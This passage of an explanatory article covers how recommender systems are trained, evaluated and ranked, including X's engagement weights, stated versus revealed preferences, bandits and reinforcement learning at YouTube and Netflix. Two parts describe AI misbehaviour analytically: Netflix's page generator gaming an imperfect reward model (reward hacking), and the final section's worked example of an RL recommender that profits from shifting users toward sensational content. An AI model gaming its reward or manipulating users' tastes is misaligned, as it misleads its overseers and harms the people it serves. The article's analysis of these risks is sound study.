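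The right λ depends on how noisy ratings are. In *Beyond One Epoch*, Lettich and Gupta (2026) analyse a model with one number per item. Their best weight on an estimate is equivalent to n ÷ (n + λ), where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of true tastes. If tastes for horror typically differ by half a star between people, and single ratings scatter by a full star around each person's taste, λ is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. Under those assumptions, using the raw average instead of the weighted estimate adds 0.8 to the expected squared error with one rating, but only 0.008 with twenty.

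Regularisation pulls predictions for people with little data towards the average taste. This is the best guess across everyone who has rated one horror film highly, since many of them just liked that film. But it is wrong for a newcomer who loves horror, who will see ordinary recommendations until their record grows. The same goes for someone who uses the service twice a year.

### The second pass over the data

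Matrix factorisation goes through the ratings many times, but the large neural networks that predict clicks often get worse on a second pass through their data. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) documented this at the Chinese retailer Alibaba and called it the one-epoch phenomenon, an epoch being one full pass over the training data. Accuracy on new data rose throughout the first pass and dropped abruptly at the start of the second. Image-recognition models usually train for hundreds of passes and overfit gradually.

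The Alibaba team found that shrinking the network didn't help, even when each embedding held a single number. Neither did two standard remedies, weight decay (a penalty much like the one above) and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training). The rarity of the inputs did matter. These models hold an embedding for every user, product and brand ID, and the rarest half of the IDs accounted for only 2.5% of all occurrences. When the team merged or dropped rare IDs, the collapse became milder, but the model also became less accurate.

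Lettich and Gupta, who work at Meta, attribute the collapse to a kind of leaked answer. On the first pass, the model predicts each click before that click has influenced anything, then adjusts the embeddings to fit what happened. On the second pass, those embeddings already contain a trace of the answer, and the part of the network that combines them learns to rely on this trace, which new examples lack. Lettich and Gupta compare this to predicting a student's exam score from an average that includes the same exam. The prediction is perfect but useless if the student has taken only one exam, and the same is true for an ID that has appeared only once.

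The researchers tested the idea by producing the damage within a single pass. They updated the embeddings on a small batch of examples, then scored the same batch again to train the rest of the network. Loss, a measure of error, rose by 2% to 13% on new data across three datasets, and the network became far more sensitive to its embeddings, especially the rare ones. When they reversed the order of the two updates, the results stayed close to normal. The experiment shows that leaked answers are enough to cause harm, but it doesn't show how much of the usual collapse they explain.

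The size of the collapse varies across datasets. Lettich and Gupta measured accuracy as the chance that the model scores a positive example above a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On film ratings, accuracy fell from 0.677 to 0.510 over four plain passes. On Amazon electronics, it improved slightly on the second pass and began to fall only on the third.

Engineers have found several ways to train for more than one pass. *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2023) proposed resetting all the embeddings before each pass, which erases the traces along with everything else the embeddings had stored, and reported benefits at the video service Kuaishou. Li and Lyu (2025), in *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models*, attribute the overfitting to embeddings that grow without limit. Their method, which Alibaba uses in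 production, shrinks an embedding more the longer its ID has gone unseen, so the penalty falls mainly on rare IDs. Lettich and Gupta instead penalise the network for relying on poorly supported embeddings. With this penalty, four passes beat one on all three datasets, by 0.006 to 0.023, although two passes did better still on the film data. The embeddings kept growing while accuracy improved, which suggests that growth does not fully explain the overfitting.

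Many teams simply stop after one pass. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) describes doing so as "production practice".

### Interests that have passed

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Christoph Trattner (2026), who researches news recommenders, asks readers to imagine spending two weeks reading everything about a serious illness and watching explainer videos while a friend is tested for it. The results are reassuring and everyone moves on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

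Regularisation does little here. A fortnight of anxious reading might produce a hundred clicks, and with λ = 4 the formula above would keep 96% of the estimate. Testing the model on a random held-out sample from those two weeks wouldn't reveal a fault either, because the model would correctly predict that the reader opened articles about the illness. Clicks are also a poor measure of what people want, but even a perfect measure of what this reader wanted in those two weeks would be out of date by the next month.

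One remedy is time decay, which gives old behaviour less weight:

weight = 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

A hundred articles read 60 days ago count as 25 with a half-life of 30 days, and as about a quarter of one article with a half-life of a week. The shorter setting clears the illness from the feed quickly, but it also discards things the reader would like the service to keep. Even with the 30-day half-life, forty skiing articles read last winter, 300 days ago, count as 0.04 of an article just as the new season starts.

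Fast decay also brings back the problem of thin data. With a half-life of a week, someone who reads one article a day never accumulates a total weight of more than about 11, however long they use the service. With a half-life of 30 days, the limit is about 44. The faster the decay, the more the system's estimates depend on a handful of recent clicks, and the more it needs a penalty that pulls those estimates towards the average.

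A system can also keep two profiles, one built from the last few days or the current session and one from many months, and combine them when scoring an item. This could let it respond to a temporary interest without losing track of lasting ones. Suppose a news app gives the two profiles equal weight. During the fortnight, an article on the illness matches the short-term profile at 0.9 and the long-term one at 0.1, for a score of 0.5. A football report matches them at 0.1 and 0.8 and scores slightly lower, at 0.45. A month later, the illness article no longer matches the short-term profile and matches the long-term one at only 0.2, so its score drops to 0.1. The reader has gone back to football, which ranks first again.

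Neither method can identify an interest as temporary while it lasts. On day fourteen, the record of someone worried about a friend may look the same as that of someone beginning a medical degree.

Gusak and colleagues provide some evidence that stale data can make recommendations worse. They first trained a model on a dataset of Amazon beauty products, holding back the most recent data to choose the model's settings. When they retrained it with that data included, its score on later purchases rose from 0.022 to 0.040, on a measure that gives more credit for ranking the right item near the top. This was the largest gain they highlighted, and some of it came from having more data rather than newer data.

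### Methods tuned to a benchmark

Researchers outside the big companies rarely get to try a recommender on live users. They test it offline by hiding part of an old dataset and checking whether the method can predict it. A team that tries fifty variants this way and publishes the one with the best score has, in effect, fitted its method to the test data, because some of that variant's lead comes from accidents of the dataset.

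Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, examined neural networks designed to infer the purpose behind a visit, such as comparing products or just browsing. They found 13 recent papers in leading journals and conferences and got the code running for five. For two of those five, the code did not produce the published results even with the recommended settings. They then carefully tuned several older, simpler methods and ran them on the same data. For each of the five models, at least one older method performed better.

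Some margins were larger. On a dataset of check-ins at places, a model published in 2024 placed 20.6% of the hidden items in its top 20 recommendations. A simple method that follows links between users and the items they share placed 24.5%, and a neighbour method of the kind that predates the Netflix Prize placed 23.5%. On a fashion dataset, the neighbour method was more accurate than another of the neural models and took under three minutes, compared with about 33 hours to train the neural model.

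The newer models most likely did better in published comparisons because researchers put less effort into tuning the competing methods. Several papers had fixed the length of the embeddings for every competing method instead of finding the best length for each, and none shared the code for its competitors. Faulty versions of Bayesian Personalised Ranking have also made newer methods look better by comparison. Shehzad and colleagues studied only five models from one research area, and they cite other work in which complex models do beat well-tuned simple ones.

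A fair comparison can still mislead if the dataset is too easy. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation*, found that 86.6% of 94 recent papers on recommenders that generate the next item used Amazon review data. They then wrote a rule that involves no training. It takes the last one or two items a person reviewed, looks up what other people reviewed next, follows those links a step or two further, and ranks the results mainly by how similar their descriptions are. The rule beat the best modern model by 38% on Amazon's sports data and 44% on its CD data.

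A high score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood someone's long history. When Han and colleagues gave an established neural model only the last item as input, its hit rate on beauty products fell only slightly, from 6.2% to 6.0%. The rule was competitive on 10 of 14 datasets, and more complex models had a clearer advantage where the rule's shortcuts were weaker.

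### Answers from the future

The most popular offline test for models that predict a person's next item is leave-one-out, which hides each user's last interaction and trains the model on everything else. The model sees only the earlier part of each person's history, but because people stop using a service at different times, it can still learn from data recorded after the interaction it has to predict. If Ana's last rating dates from 2014 and Ben's from 2019, the model learns from ratings Ben made after 2014 and then predicts what Ana rated in 2014.

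Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, measured the effects of leakage by adding later data to the training set one year at a time. All four models they tested recommended items that didn't yet exist. In one test on reviews of local businesses, about one in twelve of a neural model's recommendations was for a business that had not yet been reviewed, when the training set included five extra years of data.

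This kind of leakage can raise or lower scores. The same neural model's accuracy rose by as much as 90% on one dataset and fell by as much as 38% on another. Later data can reveal useful patterns, but it can also lead a model to recommend items from the future, which can never count as correct. The models' ranking also changed, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct the comparison.

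A more realistic test is to pick one cut-off date for everybody, train the model on what came before and predict what came after. Few researchers do this. Gusak and colleagues checked 75 papers on such next-item models from 2022 to 2024 and found that 77.3% used leave-one-out or a variant of it. They also compared several kinds of test with a close imitation of real use, in which the model predicts each interaction after the cut-off in turn. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that two tests rank all the models and settings in the same order. Leave-one-out scored 0.71, which means that it ranked roughly one pair in seven in the opposite order. Predicting only each person's last interaction after the cut-off scored 0.83, and predicting a random one scored 0.91.

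Shehzad and colleagues found a cruder leak in a music dataset that came with one of the five intent-aware models. The training and test data overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users.

### Offline scores and live results

Even a clean offline test, whatever dates it uses, relies on a log of people's reactions to what an earlier system showed them. If a new system recommends a film that the old one never showed, the test counts the recommendation as wrong, even though the viewer might have loved it. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, call offline evaluation an imperfect proxy for this reason, but expect researchers to keep relying on it because outsiders can't check companies' live experiments.

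A live experiment, or A/B test, gives different versions of a system to different groups of users at the same time. *ZoRRO* (2026) reports one for a news recommender with the same name. ZoRRO beat NRMS, an established neural model, on a news publisher's past data, but NRMS got a higher click rate from the publisher's live readers. ZoRRO favoured recent articles more strongly than NRMS did, which seems to have helped it more on the past data than with live readers.

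Sometimes a model does well in offline tests but fails in live use because of engineering problems. Pinterest built models to predict which advertisements would lead to a purchase or similar action, and the models cut one measure of offline error by 20–45%, according to daily.dev. In live tests, the models made no difference or did harm. They lacked some of the data they had been trained on. The vectors for users and for items also came from different versions of the model, so their dot products no longer meant what they had in training.

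Offline scores can help predict how a recommender will perform with users. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes a large live experiment at the German retailer OTTO, which found offline measures that tracked clicks, purchases after a click and units sold. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. Better offline scores generally went with better results for the simulated users, but each further improvement offline brought a smaller one online. The ranking of the recommenders also depended on how much data they started with, so the best method on a small research dataset may not be the best for a company with far more data.

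## How predictions become a ranked feed

Even a model that predicts people's reactions perfectly doesn't settle which post should come first. One post may be more likely to get a like and another more likely to start an argument, and somebody has to decide how much each outcome counts. Social media companies commonly do this with a weighted engagement score, like the one that orders X's feed:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

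The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. If they change the weights, the same predictions produce a different feed.

### The weights at X

X is the main public example. It published its ranking code on 20 January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, had promised new releases every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the larger release of 15 May, X still left out the values of the weights. X added working weights on 13 August, in a release that also included the code for filtering out problematic posts, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. (Researchers had complained that the January release did little to explain how X works, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).)

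These are some of the August weights:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Quoting the post | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Viewing, per second | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Suppose the software is choosing between two posts for a reader called Dana. Post A is a photo of a heron, and post B is an opinion about parking charges. With invented probabilities and only three of the actions, the scores are:

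| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.100 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| Reply | 0.005 × 5 = 0.025 | 0.04 × 5 = 0.200 |
| "Not interested" | 0.001 × −43.2 = −0.043 | 0.002 × −43.2 = −0.086 |
| Score | 0.082 | 0.139 |

Post B, about parking, ranks higher, although Dana is four times as likely to like the heron post and twice as likely to dismiss B. Her greater chance of replying to B outweighs both. If X had set the reply weight below about 3.4, the heron post would have ranked first.

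X keeps adjusting the weights. By November, the weight for a like was 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" was −53.07. With those values and the same reply weight, post B would still rank higher, but only by 0.129 to 0.114.

### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, explains that the weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will take an action. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, so the many people who divided 234 by 0.5 were wrong to conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes.

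If the model estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that Dana will report a post, the penalty is 234 × 0.00001 = 0.00234. A roughly 0.5% chance that she will like the post offsets this. The weight for reports is large because they are rare, and a smaller weight would have almost no effect on the ranking. According to comments in the code, the weights in general partly compensate for how often people take each action. A weight of 20 for copying a link therefore doesn't mean that X values one copied link as much as forty likes.

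Reports can still matter in other ways. A wave of them could influence moderators, or enter the training data and change later predictions.

The same mistake appeared after Twitter's 2023 code release. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with, and equates one reply of the last kind with 150 likes. Scores also don't translate directly into audience size. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that their reach could have grown less than twofold or more than fourfold. A higher score helps only if it moves a post above others in someone's feed, and the reactions it gets there affect who sees it next.

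### Adjustments to the score

X then adjusts each post's total score. When several posts by one author are candidates for the feed, the highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. According to JOPR, it does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows, so only those accounts' original posts avoid this reduction. The software can also move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place.

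If a stranger wrote the post about parking, its score drops from 0.139 to 0.104, which is still higher than the heron photo's. But X makes another exception for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other, adding 15 to the reply weight to raise it from 5 to 20. If Dana and the heron's photographer follow each other, her chance of replying adds 0.100 to the photo's score instead of 0.025. The photo then scores 0.157 and ranks above the parking post. The bonus adds little to the score of a friend's post that Dana is very unlikely to answer.

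Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has explained why the company made this change. He wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into reacting angrily, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). People who replied in anger were shown more such posts. Bier said boosting friends' posts had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, which is the company's own account of its product. He called it a 15x boost, but in the August code the bonus makes the reply weight only four times as large.

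### Doing and wanting

The formula counts an angry reply as a sign that the person wants more posts like the one they replied to. Ranking by engagement relies mostly on what economists call "revealed preferences", which are inferred from people's choices, rather than "stated preferences", which people report when asked.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate the difficulty with a bowl of potato chips. A party guest eats nearly all of them before noticing. The host could take this as a sign that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right. The host can't tell from how much the guest ate whether the guest would welcome a refill.

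Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user views one item after another. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, it gets no further value from the session, but the user stays until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self.

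Let *v* be the average value of an item that the reflective self wants, and *W* the value of spending the same time on something else. The user views 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) wanted items on average, each with a net benefit of *v* − *W*. The user then views an average of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) unwanted items, each of which wastes time worth *W*. This gives:

average session length = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

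average benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The company can measure session length but not benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. With *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, raising it has these effects:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
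| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off by 1.5, so the reflective self stops opening the app. The company sees sessions nearly triple in length and then loses the customer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only moreishness, the level that gives the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. The model would explain why a service's heaviest users sometimes announce that they are deleting their accounts.

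Longer sessions can also benefit users. If *p* stays at 0 and better content raises *q* from 0.8 to 0.89, users again view about nine items, but their benefit rises from 10 to 18. A company that looks only at session length can't distinguish this case from the third row of the table, where nine items give a benefit of 6.

The company in this model wants its users to be happy and has no interest in profit, but it still harms them because it mistakes what they do for what they want. Changing a company's incentives would therefore not be enough to solve the problem. But the argument is theoretical, and it assumes that people correctly foresee how much they will get out of a visit. It also treats the preferences people have on reflection as their real ones. Someone who sees nothing wrong with spontaneously watching silly videos for an hour could reject that assumption.

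### An audit of Twitter's feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feeds. The extension covered the screen while it worked, so nobody saw the tweets in advance. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

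The participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions its author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side. The chronological tweets were the baseline and reflected people's own choices of whom to follow. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

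The differences are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Twitter's ranking compared with chronological order | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
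| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the tweets in Twitter's engagement-based feed very slightly better than those in the chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed, so their behaviour didn't match the preferences they reported, especially on politics.

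The audit compared single tweets at one moment, so it provides little evidence of lasting effects on anyone's opinions. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. The algorithm also influenced the baseline, since people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. Readers may misjudge an author's emotions, but Milli and colleagues got similar results when they had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets.

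A later study suggests that replies account for part of the gap. Ziv Epstein and colleagues collected feeds from 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and asked them about 19 personal values, including humility and hedonism. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to promote a post into the For You feed if the post conflicted with the user's values than if it matched them. Posts from accounts that users followed did reflect the users' values.

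The meaningful mismatch Epstein saw between people's values and the posts they engaged with was in replies, which made up only 6.8% of the interactions, according to 404 Media. This fits Bier's explanation of ragebait. The study was observational, so it can't show that replies caused the mismatch, and it predates the friends' bonus and the weights X published in August 2026.

### Why companies don't just ask

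Engagement carries information about what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it nearly maximises users' benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They also show that engagement can be misleading even when users don't act impulsively. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching for an hour when one short video would have answered their question.

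Surveys yield too little data to rank every post, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check where engagement is a good guide. If people report more satisfaction after longer sessions, the company can rely more on engagement. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. A company could also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare the answers with how long they actually stayed. In the example above with a moreishness of 0.8, users want to see five items and end up seeing nine.

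A model can also learn from a few explicit responses and predict the missing ones, as Meta did with its survey of Reels viewers. X's formula similarly uses the predicted chance that a user will tap "not interested", which the model estimates for every post even though few people tap it. Stated preferences are therefore already part of an engagement score, and the company decides how much they count.

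Giving more weight to stated preferences has its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's selection. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed also made no significant difference to how people felt about either side. The researchers concluded that ranking by stated preference could increase exposure to content that reinforces existing beliefs.

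The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter for engagement. Given a larger choice, people might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents. The researchers also tried a variant that put less hostile tweets first when a person had rated several equally. This greatly reduced hostility without giving people more content from their own side.

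Research on Facebook had found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that the kind of group may explain the difference. People may favour their own race or religion partly on impulse, but prefer their own political side even on reflection. If so, a feed based on considered preferences would reduce narrowing by race or religion but increase it by politics.

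Platforms could also ask people about their values instead of individual posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the resulting order did not correlate with the order of their engagement-based feeds. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' own values, but he told 404 Media that he worries about "value echo chambers".

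People may also care about the mix of posts in a feed. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished between what draws engagement and what an ideal news feed should put first. They also judged each feed as a whole, by the balance and variety of its perspectives. Someone might be glad to see one article from a political opponent in a feed of ten, but not ten. X's model scores each post without considering the others, so no choice of weights in the sum can express that preference.

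## Reinforcement learning and the incentive to change the user

A weighted score ranks posts by what the model already predicts for a single request. It leaves out two effects of a recommendation. The system can learn about the person from their response, and the item can change what that person wants later. Bandit methods account for the first effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward to choose actions that raise total reward over time, can account for both. A system trained this way may therefore have an incentive to change its users' tastes.

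### Choosing in order to learn

A contextual bandit picks an item for a person, records the response and updates its estimates before the next choice. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them must decide whether to stay with the machine that has paid best so far or try the others. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied the idea to a news box on Yahoo's front page, where articles came and went quickly and many visitors were new. A click earned a reward of 1 and no click earned 0. The system gets no feedback on articles it doesn't show, so if it always shows the one with the highest estimate, it may never correct an estimate that is too low for another.

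One simple remedy is to show a random article on a small share of visits, but this tries known duds as often as unknown articles. The Yahoo method, LinUCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty instead:

score = estimated reward + α × uncertainty

where α sets how much the system explores. In full, if *x* is the list of numbers that describes this visitor and this article, the score is *x*·θ + α√(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*). The coefficients θ come from past clicks on the article. The matrix *A* starts as the identity matrix and grows by *xx*ᵀ each time the system shows the article.

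In the simplest case, *x* is a single number that always equals 1. After *n* showings, the estimate is then clicks ÷ (*n* + 1) and the uncertainty is 1 ÷ √(*n* + 1). With α = 1, an established article and a new one might compare like this:

| Article | Times shown | Clicks | Estimate | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 99 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| New | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
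| New, later on | 24 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The new article goes first, despite its lower estimate. After 24 showings and only four clicks, it has fallen behind the established one.

With more numbers in *x*, the uncertainty depends on the user. Suppose the first number is 1 for football fans, the second is 1 for gardeners, and the system has shown a football article to 99 fans and no gardeners. The uncertainty is 0.1 for a fan and 1 for a gardener, as if the article were brand new, so the bonus may lead the system to show football to a gardener, which a content-based filter would never have done. Exploration can therefore widen what people see, and it also lets the system learn whether people like obscure items. But the system explores only to improve its estimates. If gardeners don't click, the bonus shrinks and football disappears from their pages again.

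On a log of 33 million events, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored differences between visitors, and its advantage grew when data were scarcer. Yahoo had chosen the articles in this log at random, so the researchers could replay it and count only the visits where LinUCB would have picked the same article. This avoids the distortion in logs where an earlier system selected the articles.

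### Adding time

This kind of bandit assumes that showing an article changes the system's estimates but leaves the visitor as they were. Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The state is what the system knows about the person at a given moment, usually their history. The action is the item it shows, and the reward is a number that represents the response. The policy is the rule that sets the probability of showing each item in each state. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

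return = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next response matters.

In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) describe a music feed in which each track earns a reward of 1 if the listener taps the like button, plus a tenth of the share of the track they hear. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Suppose a listener plays a familiar song and the next two tracks to the end but likes none of them. The return is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271. If the listener instead hears half of an unfamiliar song without liking it, then likes the next two tracks and plays them in full, the return is 0.05 + 0.99 + 0.891 = 1.931. A system that considers only the next track picks the familiar song, while one that considers all three picks the unfamiliar one.

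REINFORCE is a standard method for learning such a policy. The software picks an item according to the policy's current probabilities and adds up the discounted rewards that follow to get the return. It then adjusts the model to make that choice more likely in similar states, by an amount proportional to the return. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, choices with high returns become more likely and the rest become less likely.

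### Learning from an older system's choices

REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained also made the choices recorded in the training data. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained a model to select from millions of videos at YouTube. The assumption didn't hold there because their logs came from earlier versions of the model and from other recommenders that they didn't control.

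Suppose the old system showed video A 90 times and video B 10 times, and that A earned 1 point per showing and B earned 2. The totals are 90 and 20, so naive training would favour A, though B is better. Off-policy correction multiplies each example by a ratio:

weight = new policy's probability of the choice ÷ old policy's probability of the choice

If the new policy currently gives each video a 50% chance, A's examples get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 and B's get 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. The weighted totals are 50 and 100, which matches the true difference in value.

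Chen and colleagues simulated a harder case, with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old policy that favoured the worst ones. With the correction, the policy learned to pick the best item every time, whereas training without it converged on a policy that picked the best item only 4.5% of the time, no more often than the worst.

YouTube had no record of the old probabilities, so the team trained a second output of the same network to estimate them. The ratios can also become very large. If the old system showed a video once in 10,000 requests and the new policy would show it once in 100, the weight is 100, so one chance view counts as much as a hundred ordinary ones. The researchers capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%, probably because the model had overfitted to a few chance successes.

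In a live experiment, the correction nearly tripled the share of selections that came from outside the most-recommended videos. Without the correction, a video could keep its place just because the old system had favoured it, so here reinforcement learning tools worked against popularity bias. Viewing time didn't change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos. The team also tried exploration, with the software drawing videos from the policy's own probabilities instead of always taking the top ones. Completely random choices would have risked inappropriate recommendations. Training the model on such exploration data from 5% of users raised viewing time by 0.07%.

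YouTube recommends a whole page of videos, known as a slate, and the number of possible slates is far too large to consider them one by one. Chen and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that a viewer responds to at most one video on the page and that its value doesn't depend on the others. If the software fills the page with *K* independent draws, a video with probability π appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − π)^*K*. Training for that outcome multiplies each update by

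*K*(1 − π)^(*K* − 1)

With *K* = 16, the multiplier is 13.8 for a promising video whose probability is still 1%. At 30% it is 0.08, because the video already has a 99.7% chance of being on the page. Training then stops raising its probability, which leaves room for other good videos. This change raised viewing time by 0.85% and slightly reduced the number of videos watched. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the gains from the YouTube experiments can't be added together, because each improvement became the baseline for the next.

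### Long-term rewards in 2026

YouTube's simplification rules out the case of a reader who welcomes one article from a political opponent but not ten. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix model that can account for such combinations. The model generates a homepage one row and one title at a time, and each choice depends on what is already there. The reward for the page is the sum of the rewards for the titles a member sees on it. A series watched in one night gets a higher reward than ten minutes of a film, and an abandoned title gets a negative reward.

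Netflix members have never seen most of the pages the first model could produce, so a second model predicts each page's reward, and reinforcement learning trains the first to raise that prediction. The first model may learn to produce pages that the second overrates, a problem called reward hacking. To limit this, training penalises the first model for moving too far from the kind of page Netflix already serves. In offline tests, the titles on a page became more varied, although variety wasn't part of the reward. The predicted reward also rose, but it came from the same model that had guided the training, so the researchers call this evaluation largely circular.

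Netflix has not yet released the version trained by reinforcement learning. The version it tested on members, which raised its main engagement measure by 0.24%, learned to predict the value of each row and title separately.

Li and colleagues, the Netflix team behind GenRec, made a similar choice. Reinforcement learning brought further gains in their early experiments, but it was expensive to run. They kept GenRec's reward-weighted loss, which gives extra weight to viewing linked to long-term satisfaction, because it is simpler and more stable. If Netflix's reward models give one viewing three times the value of another, an error in predicting the first counts three times as much in training. GenRec therefore doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations.

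Matveev and colleagues come closer to full reinforcement learning. The YouTube correction used the ratio for the current choice only, while theirs multiplies the ratios for up to ten successive choices. They tested it only offline, on a public dataset of five billion music interactions. Their preferred estimate of the reward per session was 0.631, compared with 0.618 for the same model trained only to predict tracks that people liked or finished. Such estimates are shaky, as another method put the new policy at 1.468, when the average in the actual data was 0.586. They also point out that OneRec, a reinforcement learning recommender already in use, learns to match a ranking model's predictions and doesn't optimise long-term reward.

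### Why changing the user can pay

Suppose a system makes ten recommendations to one person and gets a reward for each click. Balanced content gets an average of 0.5 clicks per recommendation throughout. Sensational content gets only 0.3 at first, but after three recommendations the person has come to like it, and it gets 0.8 from then on.

| Content | Steps 1–3 | Steps 4–10 | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
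| Balanced | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 5.0 |
| Sensational | 0.3 each | 0.8 each | 6.5 |

A short-sighted system picks balanced content because 0.5 is higher than 0.3, while a far-sighted one picks sensational content because its total is higher. The far-sighted system only has to learn that one sequence of recommendations leads to more clicks than another. It can change the person's taste without being instructed to and without having a concept of taste.

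The result depends on how many steps the system optimises over. Over five steps, both kinds of content earn 2.5 clicks, so sensational content earns more only when the system counts at least six. If it counts all ten steps but discounts later clicks by a factor of γ per step, sensational content has the higher total only when γ is above about 0.76.

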